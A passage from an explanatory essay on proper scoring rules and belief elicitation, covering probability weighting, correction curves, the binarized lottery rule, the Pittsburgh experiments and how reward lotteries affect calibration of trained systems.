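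A training objective can have the same corner. For example, an objective might average only the worst fifth of outcomes within each group of questions that the model can't tell apart. This objective is rank-dependent, with a $w$ that stays at 0 up to $p=0.8$ and then rises linearly to 1, passing one half at $p=0.9$. With Brier rewards, a model trained successfully on this objective would report 0.5 for everything that happens between 10% and 90% of the time, and 0.75 for things that happen 95% of the time.

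### Tailoring the rule to the forecaster's utility

A payer who knows the forecaster's utility function can undo the effect of that function's curvature by paying the inverse utility of a proper score. Carvalho examined what this correction does when the forecaster is rank-dependent. The forecaster's utility from each payment is then the score itself, so it maximises an average of the scores weighted by its decision weights. Those weights are never negative and add up to 1, so mathematically they form a probability distribution. A proper rule leads a forecaster to report the distribution it uses to average the scores, so this one reports its decision weights. With a belief of 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.61$, it reports 0.607.

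Tversky and Kahneman fitted a different parameter, 0.69, for losses, so the sign of the payments also affects the report. Subtracting the same constant from every payment can change this forecaster's report, though it wouldn't change an expected-score maximiser's. In Carvalho's example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 reports 0.607 if all the scores are positive and 0.743 if all are negative.

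His result takes the ranking of the payments as given, which causes a problem in the flat stretch. With a belief of 0.6, the event has a decision weight of 0.47 if it is the better-paid outcome, but under the Brier score a report of 0.47 would make it the worse-paid one. No report matches the decision weight it produces, so the forecaster reports 0.5. Similarly, with three outcomes and beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best reports under the quadratic score are about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The forecaster reports the same probability for the second and third outcomes despite believing the second is three times as likely.

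When the payments have a strict ranking, the payer can work out the forecaster's beliefs from the reports if it knows $w$. Suppose the three reports are 0.53, 0.34 and 0.13, and the first outcome pays best. Since $w(0.70)=0.53$, the forecaster's probability for the first outcome is 0.70. The first two reports add up to 0.87, and $w(0.98)=0.87$, so the forecaster's probability for the second outcome is $0.98-0.70=0.28$. That leaves 0.02 for the third outcome, compared with the reported 0.13.

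This calculation depends on having the right theory. Carvalho also tried a model by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank in a different way, and got a report of 0.569 for the same belief of 0.8. Carvalho had not found a way to adapt the scoring rule to another of Birnbaum's models, which he says predicts choices better than some rank-dependent ones.

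### A correction curve from events with known chances

Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, proposed a correction for the distortions caused by utility and by decision weights. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, found a way to correct reports without measuring either.

The method starts by asking the forecaster for reports on events with known chances, such as dice rolls, under the same payment rule as the real questions. Plotting these reports against the known chances gives a correction curve. To correct a later report on a real question, we find the known chance for which the forecaster gave the same report. If it reports 61% on a question about a share price, and also reported 61% for a dice roll with an 80% chance, its real probability for the share price question is 80%.

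This works because the event affects the best report only through its decision weight. If two events lead to the same report, and that report is not on the flat stretch, they must have the same weight and, since $w$ is strictly increasing, the same probability. Utility may be curved and $w$ may have any strictly increasing shape, because the same distortions apply to the dice and to the share price.

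The experiment had 93 participants. Each gave 100 judgments about shares and then 20 about dice, as Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues describe in *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*. For each share question, the participant saw a graph of a real share price on the Amsterdam exchange from January to June of an unnamed year, and judged how likely the price was to be in a marked area on 31 December. For the dice questions, participants judged statements such as "the outcome is in the range 01-25" about two ten-sided dice that together gave a number from 1 to 100. The known probabilities of these statements went up to 100% in steps of five percentage points.

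Participants had a table of scores from 0 to 10,000. A judgment of 30%, for example, earned 5,100 points if the statement was true and 9,100 if it was false. The instructions also explained why honest judgments score highest on average. If it snowed in Amsterdam in March in 35 years out of 100, someone who said 30% every year would collect 770,000 points in total, and someone who said 35% would collect 772,500. The instructions then warned that the real questions would not repeat like this, that there was no right answer, and that participants should choose what they liked best.

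The experiment had three treatments. In the first, the computer picked one question at random and paid a euro for every 500 points. In the second, participants received the sum of all 120 scores divided by 60,000, in euros. Both paid at most 20 euros, but only the first let one unlucky outcome reduce the payment to zero. The third treatment also paid for every question, but its instructions replaced "probability judgment" with "number", so participants chose between payments with no hint that the number should be a probability.

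On the dice questions, participants said 50% in 15.3% of cases, or about three questions in twenty. Honest reports would have done so in 5%. A forecaster with the Tversky–Kahneman function and linear utility, restricted to whole percentages, would have said 50% on seven of the twenty questions. Kothiyal and colleagues draw the curve for square-root utility and a different weighting function. Its flat stretch runs only from 0.43 to 0.57, which would cover three of the twenty questions. The match with the data is suggestive, but an average of three could also come from a minority of participants who said 50% very often.

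The experiment showed that the correction is practical for reports other than 50%, and Kothiyal and colleagues note that the loss of information around one half was not prominent in it. But the lower half of the curve needed an extra assumption. Under the ordinary quadratic score, the less likely outcome always pays less, so reports can't be used to measure the weight it would have if it paid more. Offerman and colleagues filled in the lower half as a mirror image of the upper half. This is legitimate if the forecaster's beliefs in an event and in its opposite add up to 1, which isn't true of some people.

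### Adding a constant to one payment

Kothiyal and colleagues fix both problems by adding a constant to the payment for one of the two outcomes. For the Brier payment, the constant can be 1. The forecaster then gets $2-(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. The rule stays proper, as it did with the smaller bonus for rain earlier, but the report that pays the same either way moves all the way to 0. The payment if the event happens is now never lower than the payment if it doesn't, so the event's weight is $w(p)$ whatever the forecaster reports, and the corner disappears.

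With linear utility, the best report is $w(p)$, the second column of the table. Beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which all gave a report of 0.5 before, now give 0.37, 0.42 and 0.47. These reports are not honest, and even the belief of 0.5, which the ordinary Brier score happened to elicit correctly, is now misreported. But the curve now rises everywhere, so the payer can match each report to a known chance and read off the belief. The payer also doesn't need the mirror-image assumption, because it measures the lower half directly.

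The repair needs a bounded score. The log score's penalty for a report of zero is unlimited if the event happens, so no finite bonus can offset it. Kothiyal and colleagues also restrict their analysis to payments that are never negative, since people may weight losses differently. They did not test the method in an experiment. They warn that when reports are noisy, a shallow stretch of the curve is nearly as much of a problem as a flat one. In the example, $w$ rises only from 0.32 to 0.47 as the belief goes from 0.3 to 0.6, so an error of two points in the report becomes an error of about four points in the recovered belief.

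### When the forecaster has no single probability

A forecaster may also be unsure what the probability is and dislike that uncertainty itself. In the *max-min* model, the forecaster considers a range of probabilities and chooses the report whose lowest expected payment within that range is highest. If it thinks the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, the Brier score leads it to report 0.6. If the range is 0.4 to 0.7, it reports 0.5, because that report pays the same whether or not it rains, and every other report has a lower worst-case expected payment.

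Chambers (2008), in *Proper scoring rules for general decision models*, proved that a max-min forecaster always announces a probability from its set, and that for every probability in the set, some scoring rule would make the forecaster announce it. For example, when the range is 0.4 to 0.7, the bonus of 1 produces a report of 0.4 if it is paid for rain and 0.7 if it is paid for dry weather. Together, the two reports reveal the whole range. One report isn't enough in general, because a forecaster with a range of 0.45 to 0.6 gives the same report under the plain Brier score as one with a range of 0.4 to 0.7. Chambers also proved that no proper scoring rule exists for a broad class of preferences in which the decision weights needn't add up to 1.

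Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper scoring rules with general preferences*, characterise the best report under any proper rule for forecasters that may dislike risk, unknown probabilities or both. Their technique is duality, which turns the forecaster's choice of a report into a search for the belief that is worst for it. For the cautious forecasters discussed so far, the answer has a compact form:

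$$r = \arg\min_q \,\big[\,G(q) + c(q)\,\big]$$

Here $G(q)$ is the score that an honest forecaster with belief $q$ would expect, and $c(q)$ is a penalty for moving $q$ away from what the forecaster believes. For a max-min forecaster, the penalty is zero inside the range and infinite outside it. The pessimistic rank-dependent forecaster has the same kind of penalty, with a range from $w(p)$ to $1-w(1-p)$, the two middle columns of the table. It reports 0.5 whenever that range contains 0.5. For exponential utility, the penalty is the relative entropy of $q$ from $p$, divided by $\theta$, and setting $\theta=2$ and $p=0.8$ gives the report of 0.67 found earlier. The Brier score's $G$ is lowest at one half, so all these forecasters shift their reports toward one half. A bonus tilts $G$, so their reports shift toward a different value.

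### Correction curves and recalibration

People who use machine-learning models already fix bad probabilities by *recalibration*. They collect questions with known answers, fit a curve from the model's stated probabilities to the observed frequencies, and pass later outputs through the curve. The method of Offerman and colleagues is similar, but its correction curve estimates what the forecaster believes rather than how often the event happens.

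Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80% on certain days but reports 61%, and it rains on 70% of those days. The correction curve turns 61% into 80%, and recalibration turns it into 70%. The 70% is the right number for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but predicting the forecaster's own bets or checking whether it is honest requires the 80%. Recalibration corrects the misreporting and the mistaken belief in one adjustment, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

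Reports distorted by probability weighting are easy to confuse with biased beliefs, because beliefs may also lean towards the middle. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a pull towards the centre in reported beliefs and ruled out the payment rule as its cause. The reports were consistent with well-defined beliefs that differed from the truth, and they correlated with how the same people bid in auctions. A correction curve would rightly leave such a bias in place, whereas recalibration would remove it.

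Neither method can restore information that the report doesn't contain. Suppose a forecaster reports a 0.5 chance of rain on some days when it believes the chance is 0.36 and on equally many days when it believes the chance is 0.64. If its beliefs are accurate, it rains on half of those days, so recalibration leaves the report at 0.5.

A correction curve measured on dice transfers to new questions only if the forecaster treats them as it treated the dice. The payment rule and the stakes must be the same, since both affect the report. The forecaster must be the same too, so a trained system probably needs a new curve after any further training. It must also weight unknown chances the same way as known ones. Suppose a max-min forecaster reports known chances accurately but thinks the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. It reports 0.6 both for rain and for a roll with a 60% chance, so the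 curve gives 0.6 as its belief about rain, which is only the bottom of its range. Kothiyal and colleagues say decision theorists disagree about how much of such caution belongs to the belief and how much to the attitude.

When a question states that a roll has an 80% chance, a language model may just copy that number. The correction curve would then be a straight diagonal and correct nothing, even if the model shifts its reports away from its real probabilities whenever it has to work them out itself. The treatment that asked participants for a "number" reduced a similar temptation. With a model, one could go further and describe only the payments for each report, so that it has to choose among gambles.

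## Paying the score as a chance of winning a prize

The payer can offer one fixed prize, say 8 dollars, and give forecasters with better scores a higher chance of winning it. This method needs no measurements, whereas paying the inverse utility requires knowing the forecaster's utility function, and a correction curve requires asking every forecaster extra questions.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gave this method its name. With the Brier score it has four steps:

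1. The forecaster reports a probability $r$ of rain.
2. It rains or stays dry, and the payer computes the squared error, which is $(1-r)^2$ for rain and $r^2$ for no rain.
3. The payer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, independently of the report and the weather.
4. The forecaster wins the prize if the squared error is below that number, and otherwise gets nothing.

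The forecaster wins the prize if the squared error is below a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the chance of winning is one minus the Brier score. A forecaster who reports an 0.8 probability of rain has a squared error of 0.04 if it rains, which gives a 96% chance of winning. If it doesn't rain, the squared error is 0.64 and the chance is 36%.

The payer can also run the lottery without squaring anything. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson explained it to participants using two random numbers in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). If the event happens, the forecaster wins when the report $r$ is above the smaller number. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster wins when $r$ is below the larger one. The chances of winning are the same as before. For example, if the event happens, the forecaster loses only when both numbers exceed $r$, which has probability $(1-r)^2$.

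Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, trace the idea of paying in lottery tickets to a 1961 paper by C. Smith, whom Savage credited with it. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf first tried it in an experiment in 1979, to make people bargain as if they were risk-neutral. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, give the general method, which is to take any bounded proper score, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and use the result as the chance of winning. The log score has no lower bound, so the payer must first restrict the reports, for example to between 0.01 and 0.99.

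### Why honesty wins most often

A forecaster with belief $p$ who reports $r$ has an overall chance of winning of

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2.$$

This is highest at $r=p$, so anyone who prefers a higher overall chance of the prize does best to report honestly.

This holds for an expected-utility maximiser because only two payments are possible, nothing or 8 dollars. The utility function $u$ may curve between those amounts, but the forecaster never receives an amount in between. If $c$ is the overall chance of winning, expected utility is $u(0) + c\,[u(8)-u(0)]$, which rises linearly with $c$ whatever the shape of $u$.

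The forecaster need not satisfy the independence axiom either. A rank-dependent forecaster values a chance $c$ of the prize at $w(c)$. Since $w$ is increasing, the report with the highest $c$ is still the best. With the Tversky–Kahneman function and a belief of 0.8, an honest report gives an 84% chance, which the forecaster values at 0.644 of the prize. A report of 0.7 gives an 83% chance, which the forecaster values at 0.634. Hossain and Okui prove that the rule works for the preferences in Machina's 1982 theory and in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory.

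Sandroni and Shmaya list two assumptions that remain. The first, which they call dominance, is that the forecaster prefers a higher chance of the better prize. The second, *probabilistic sophistication*, is that the forecaster assigns probabilities to events and that only those probabilities affect its choices among gambles. The reduction axiom applies here because the forecaster faces two stages, the weather and then the draw, and the proof combines the chances from both stages into a single number by multiplying and adding them. A forecaster who doesn't value the two-stage gamble by that number has no reason to maximise it.

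The guarantee does not cover a max-min forecaster, which has a range of probabilities for rain. For each outcome, rain or no rain, its chance of winning equals the old Brier payment, so its worst case is unchanged. With a range of 0.4 to 0.7, it still reports 0.5.

The rule doesn't make a forecaster report his real probability if he has an outside stake in the event. Suppose a geologist believes there is a 0.8 chance of oil, and he owns shares that would make him so rich if there were oil that the prize would be worth half as much to him as it would be otherwise. He gives winning the prize when there is oil a weight of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and winning it when there isn't a weight of 0.2, so he reports $0.4/0.6$, or about 0.67. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can elicit the probability in such a case unless the payer knows the forecaster's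 utility function completely.

### Why fixed payments cannot do the same

Liu and Saona found that if a rule with fixed payments must work for every degree of exponential risk aversion, it can reveal at most which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely. Schlag and van der Weele have a shorter proof that no such rule can reveal an exact probability when the payer knows only that the forecaster prefers more money to less.

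Suppose payments $S_1(r)$ and $S_0(r)$ made honesty the unique best choice for every forecaster. They would have to work for a risk-neutral one, which forces $S_1$ to rise with the report and $S_0$ to fall. Both functions then have slopes at almost every report. At an honest report the forecaster must have nothing to gain from a small change, so

$$\frac{u'(S_0(p))}{u'(S_1(p))} = -\frac{p\,S_1'(p)}{(1-p)\,S_0'(p)}.$$

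The right side depends only on the payments and the belief. The left side compares the value of an extra cent in the two outcomes, which depends on the utility function whenever the two payments differ. The payments can be equal for at most one report, because the difference between them grows steadily as the report rises. So the equation fails for some forecaster at nearly every belief. Schlag and van der Weele explain the intuition that the payer is uncertain about both the belief and the utility function but can condition payments only on the outcome.

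The proof does not apply to the lottery because the lottery pays in chances of a single prize instead of amounts of money, and the payer already knows how everyone ranks those chances. According to Sandroni and Shmaya, Nicolas Lambert's 2011 manuscript, *Probability elicitation for agents with arbitrary risk preferences*, characterises the whole class of mechanisms that elicit honest reports when preferences are unknown, which includes the random rule based on the Brier score.

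### A forecaster who values each ticket separately

Picture a forecaster who first decides how good each ticket is and then averages the two values according to how likely each kind of weather is. If it values a chance $c$ as $\sqrt{c}$, it values a 25% chance at half of a certain win. For a belief of 0.8, the menu looks like this:

| Report | Chance of prize if it rains | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance | Average of the square roots |
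|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% | 0.883 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% | 0.904 |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% | 0.906 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% | 0.893 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.866 |

The best report for this forecaster is about 0.74, the same as for someone with square-root utility who receives the Brier score in money. The fixed prize removes the effect of curvature over dollars, but this forecaster has the same curvature over chances of winning, which the rule doesn't remove. The forecaster satisfies compound independence but violates reduction, because it prefers the 83.6% overall chance of winning from reporting 0.74 to the 84% chance from reporting honestly.

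Without reduction, the report can also err in the other direction, so knowing that a forecaster fails to reduce is not enough to predict whether the report will be too high or too low. Suppose the forecaster applies the Tversky–Kahneman function twice, first to the chance of winning on each ticket and then to the weather. That function is steep near certainty, so raising a ticket's chance of winning from 96% to 99% is worth a lot to the forecaster. With a belief of 0.8, the best report is about 0.93. The same weighting function gives reports of 0.61 under the Brier score in money, 0.80 under the lottery with reduction, and 0.93 under the lottery without it.

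### What people did with an 8-dollar prize

The binarized rule had become the preferred method in experimental economics by the time Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested it. They asked undergraduates in Pittsburgh about a probability the students had just been told, to see whether people report honestly under the rule.

In each of ten rounds, the computer chose between a red and a blue urn. Participants saw the chance that it would pick the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and then used a slider to report how likely red was. This first report needed no calculation, so any answer other than the stated chance counted as false. Participants made two more reports after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. The prize was 8 dollars, and the chances of winning were those in the table above, with red in place of rain. At a stated chance of 80%, reporting 0.8 wins 84% of the time, 0.7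 wins 83%, and 0.6 wins 80%.

Every group read that the payment rule gave them the largest chance of winning if they reported their most accurate guess. The groups, of about 60 people each, differed in what else they learned about the rule:

- *Information*: participants read how the lottery worked, saw both chances of winning update as they moved the slider, and got feedback after each round.
- *Calculator*: they got all of this plus a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance for any belief and report.
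- *No Information*: they knew about the prize and the sentence on accuracy, but saw no chances of winning and no description of the lottery.
- *Feedback*: they started like the No Information group but learned after each round what chance their reports had earned.
- *Description*: they read the explanation with two random numbers but saw no chances of winning.

The table gives the percentage of first guesses that were false. The last two columns show how often people erred towards 50% or towards the nearer of 0% and 100% when the stated chance wasn't 50%. The few remaining errors were on the wrong side of 50%.

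| Group | All stated chances | 50% | Other than 50% | Towards 50% | Towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| No Information | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |
| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

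Showing people the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of the Information group reported the stated chance in all ten rounds, compared with half of the No Information group. The average false report in the Information group was off by almost 17 percentage points, far more than a slip of a point or two on the slider.

The calculator reduced false reports and made the two directions equally common, so the pull to the centre disappeared. False reports were still more common than in the No Information group.

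The Feedback group is the most direct evidence that the numbers caused the problem, since the same people got worse as they learned more. It fits less well with the idea that the numbers pull people's reports towards 50%. In the last two rounds, errors towards the nearer extreme were about three times as common as errors towards 50%, though this ratio is imprecise because it comes from only two rounds. Danz and colleagues describe the growing errors in this group as centre-biased, mainly because more of them occurred when the stated chance was not 50%.

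In a further test, 162 people chose among eleven pairs of tickets, each with one red and one blue, with no mention of beliefs or accuracy. They knew that the red ticket would count with a chance of 20% or 30%. When the chance was 20%, half of them chose a pair more balanced than the one with the highest overall chance of winning, and another fifth chose a more lopsided pair, so fewer than three in ten chose the best one. When it was 30%, at most 43% did.

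The distortion also appeared in beliefs that people had to work out themselves. On second and third guesses where the correct answer was moderately far from both 50% and certainty, the Information group said exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases and the No Information group in 2.9%. Danz and colleagues then repeated a 2007 study of competition by Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund, with 142 students online. When the students were not shown their chances of winning the prize, men rated their probability of coming first in a group of four 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did. When they were shown the chances, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher with only the second set of reports would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

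### Four explanations

Some people may have misunderstood the question. The No Information group provides a measure of this, because it faced the same question without the numbers. Its false-report rate away from 50% was 20.3%, compared with 52.8% in the Information group, so Danz and colleagues attribute 38% of the false reports to the task itself. A general habit of answering near the middle, like the one Crosetto and colleagues found, would also be part of this share, so it can't explain the difference between the groups.

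Others may have wanted the highest overall chance of winning but been unable to work it out. One participant thought that a 75% ticket in both cases was "my best chance of making the most money", which is wrong for any stated chance other than 50%. The calculator was meant for such people, and the false-report rate with it was 12.9 percentage points lower than the Information group's, a reduction of about a quarter. Given the standard errors of the two rates, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about half. The calculator also had people type in their true belief first, which may have encouraged them to report it.

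A hedger, by contrast, may know that the overall chance of winning is lower and still want the more balanced pair of chances. Another participant, who described themselves as risk-averse, settled near 50–50 after noticing that it gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked. Hedgers and people who can't calculate the overall chance both violate reduction, but only the latter make a mistake that a calculator could correct. Danz and colleagues attribute the remaining 37% of false reports to hedging and other features of the incentives. Ordinary risk aversion over money shouldn't matter under this rule, and it apparently didn't, because people's choices in separate gambles did not predict how often or in which direction they misreported.

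The incentives were also very flat. Missing by ten points lowered the chance of winning the 8-dollar prize by one percentage point, a loss worth 8 cents. Each guess had only a one-in-fifteen chance of counting for payment, so the expected cost was about half a cent. This explains why a weak motive or a careless calculation was enough to move the report. But flatness by itself doesn't favour one direction, since reports of 0.7 and 0.9 cost the same when the belief is 0.8, and the incentives were equally flat for people who couldn't see them.

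From these results, I am most confident that the display of the chances is the cause, and much less confident about the split between miscalculation and hedging.

### Other tests of the method

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, re-analysed the data from Pittsburgh and confirmed the bias towards the centre. A re-analysis can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, set out to test that with questions about the UK National Lottery, whose odds are known exactly. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight.

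Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) provide better evidence from new participants in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*. They compared the binarized rule with a bet that depends on a random threshold, and with asking people without paying for accuracy. The binarized rule produced larger errors than simply asking. The threshold bet also reduced accuracy, though by less, and both methods took people more time and effort.

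Skill with probabilities improved accuracy under the threshold bet but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that issued the paper, the binarized rule did poorly at every skill level. If bad arithmetic were the main problem, numerate people should have done better under the binarized rule. But Danz and colleagues found that people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking misreported less only when they had the calculator, so skill may help only people who can tell which calculation to do.

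*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), an earlier online comparison, had people report probabilities they had been given. It found no difference in average accuracy between the binarized rule, a threshold bet and a flat fee, so the harm doesn't appear in every sample. Neither comparison found that the binarized rule made such reports more accurate than simply asking.

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the Brier score paid in money. *Replication*, by Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, reports similar results from a near repeat of the study. These results are compatible with the Pittsburgh findings, because a method can beat the Brier score paid in money and still do worse than simply asking. Danz and colleagues also tested the money version online, where showing the incentives again increased false reports,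 from 25.6% to 39.2% when the true probability was not 50%.

Economists had argued for years about whether lottery tickets make people risk-neutral. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, paid one group in tickets and another in money for choosing and valuing gambles. The ticket group strayed further from risk neutrality, and the difference between the groups grew when participants could easily look up expected values. Harrison, Martinez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, used a simpler design and found a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, used two standard tests of risk attitude and found that, depending on the task, less than half of participants behaved as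 if risk-neutral. The last two results can both hold, since tickets may move the average without making most people risk-neutral. The 1999 result conflicts more directly with the 2012 one.

### Random 0 or 1 rewards for a learned system

In reinforcement learning, a designer can run this lottery directly. The system reports $r$, the question resolves as $x$, and the training program draws a reward that is 1 with probability $1-(r-x)^2$ and 0 otherwise. The system doesn't have to understand the lottery, because training depends only on the resulting reward.

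If the objective is the average reward, the lottery only adds noise. The average is the same as with the Brier reward, so honest reporting is optimal either way. Suppose a system reports either 0.8 or 0.7 for events that happen 80% of the time. With rewards of 0 or 1, it would take about 11,000 independent trials of each report for the difference in average reward to reach two standard errors. With Brier rewards, it would take about 3,300 of each.

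The lottery helps when the objective applies a nonlinear function to each reward and then averages over both outcomes and lottery draws. Under exponential utility with $\theta=2$, Brier rewards led to a report of 0.67 for these events. When the lottery makes every reward 0 or 1, the best report is 0.8, for the same reason as with the 8-dollar prize.

Paying the score as a chance of winning a prize helps only partly if the objective is the average of the worst fifth of rewards. For an event that happens 80% of the time, an honest report earns a 0 on 16% of trials, so the worst fifth includes some 1s. Any other report would leave fewer 1s there, so honesty is still best. For an event that happens between about 28% and 72% of the time, even an honest report earns a 0 on more than a fifth of trials, so the worst fifth is all zeros whatever the system reports, and training gets no signal. The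 proof assumes a forecaster who always prefers a higher chance of winning, but this objective has the same value for every chance below 80%.

Training can also fail to combine the two stages into a single chance of winning if rewards are averaged too early. Suppose an engineer tries to reduce noise by drawing the reward many times for each report and averaging the draws before applying the utility curve. The averaged reward for a report of 0.8 is then close to 0.96 or 0.36, as it was without the lottery, and under exponential utility the best report goes back to 0.67.

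The curve in the objective of Jiang, Huang and colleagues had no effect on a model that always gave the same answer, because its Brier reward didn't vary within a question. If each answer now gets its own random draw, the reward does vary. The objective for a constant report becomes the average over outcomes of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big[1+(e^{\beta}-1)\,c\big],$$

where $c$ is the chance of a reward of 1 given the outcome. This is a curve over chances, like the square root. At $\beta=4$, which is risk-seeking, the best report for events that happen 80% of the time is about 0.70. At $\beta=-2$, which is risk-averse, it is about 0.965. The directions are the reverse of the usual ones because the curve now responds to the randomness of the draw. A report near certainty makes the reward nearly predictable once the outcome is fixed, which a risk-averse objective favours.

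One advantage of separate draws is that they remove the incentive to vary the answers. At $\beta=4$, the Brier reward favoured a model that answered 1 on most attempts and 0 on the rest. With separate draws, spreading the answers out only lowers the chance of a reward under either outcome, so a constant report is best, though not an honest one. If all answers to a question share one draw, a constant report again earns the same reward every time and the curve has no effect on it, but the risk-seeking objective can again reward variation.

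These calculations concern what training reinforces. A system that instead uses a description of the rule to choose its report is in the same position as the Pittsburgh students, and its report depends on how it values two-stage gambles. A designer could tell it only that honest reports maximise its chance of reward, as in the No Information group. If it then reported honestly, it might just be following the instruction. The designer would also need to offer it the tickets alone to learn whether the incentive itself favours honesty.

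## Comparing the event with a known chance

The students in Pittsburgh had to choose among pairs of winning chances, and many chose badly. A payer can ask a simpler question: whether the forecaster would rather have a bet that pays 20 dollars if it rains tomorrow or a lottery with a 60% chance of paying 20 dollars. If the forecaster prefers the bet, the payer raises the 60% until the forecaster switches. The known chance $m$ that the forecaster finds exactly as good as the bet is its *matching probability* for rain.

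Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, presents this comparison as a list of 100 questions, each offering two options. The first option is always 20 dollars if the event occurs. The second is a chance of winning 20 dollars, which rises from 1% on the first question to 100% on the last. The forecaster names the question at which it would switch from the first option to the second. The payer then draws one question at random and pays out the option the forecaster chose on it.

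### Why utility and decision weights cancel

Suppose the forecaster has any utility function $u$ and any strictly increasing weighting function $w$. At the matching probability, the bet on rain and the lottery have the same value:

$$u(0)+w(p)\,[u(20)-u(0)] = u(0)+w(m)\,[u(20)-u(0)].$$

Both options pay either 20 dollars or nothing, so the utilities cancel and leave $w(p)=w(m)$. Since $w$ is strictly increasing, $m=p$. With the Tversky–Kahneman function and a belief of 0.8, the forecaster values both the bet on rain and an 80% lottery at only 61% of the prize. The payer therefore doesn't need to know $u$ or $w$.

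*Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who looked for an event where a person doesn't care whether the better prize is on the event or on its opposite. That person must think the two equally likely, whatever their attitude to risk. Risk attitude cancels out in the same way in the correction curve for the Brier score, but that curve has a flat stretch near one half, which a direct comparison doesn't have.

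### Disliking unknown chances

The cancellation needs the same $w$ on both sides, but many people treat unknown chances differently from known ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds red and black balls in an unknown mix and the other holds equal numbers of each. Einhorn and Hogarth, quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), describe the usual pattern. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, which suggests that they give red a probability of one half in both. Yet many prefer the known urn whether they are betting on red or black.

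Such a person's matching probabilities for red and black in the unknown urn are both below one half, so they add up to less than 1. Probability weighting alone can't produce this shortfall, which makes it a useful warning. Under the max-min model, the shortfall also measures the uncertainty. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 has a matching probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. These add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the width of the forecaster's range.

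This check may matter more for language models than for people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between betting on red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and making the same bet on an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unstated mix. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. If they assign red and black equal probabilities in the unknown urn, their matching probability for red is below 0.5. The test doesn't show how far below, because it didn't vary the known chance.

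### Drawing the threshold at random

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak introduced the random draw in 1964 to measure utility, by asking people for the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble. According to Healy, David Grether first applied it to beliefs in 1981, and several others rediscovered it, including Edi Karni, who analysed it formally in 2009. In place of a list, the forecaster states one number:

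1. The forecaster reports a probability $r$.
2. The payer draws a known chance $m$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If $m$ is at or below $r$, the forecaster wins the prize if the event happens.
4. If $m$ is above $r$, the forecaster wins the prize with chance $m$.

The forecaster gets the bet on the event with probability $r$ and wins it with probability $p$. Otherwise it gets a lottery whose chance lies between $r$ and 1. Its overall chance of winning is

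$$rp+\int_r^1 m\,dm = rp+\frac{1-r^2}{2} = \frac{1+p^2}{2}-\frac{(r-p)^2}{2},$$

which is highest at $r=p$. For a belief of 0.8, an honest report wins 82% of the time, and a report of 0.7 wins 81.5% of the time. Missing by ten points therefore costs half a percentage point, half as much as under the binarized rule.

The chance of winning is $1-(1-r)^2/2$ if the event happens and $(1-r^2)/2$ if it doesn't. Both are half of the Brier payment with a bonus of 1 for the event. That bonus removed the corner at one half for rank-dependent forecasters. As before, it also moves the report of a max-min forecaster with a range of 0.4 to 0.7 from 0.5 to 0.4.

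### Every proper rule is a mixture of decisions

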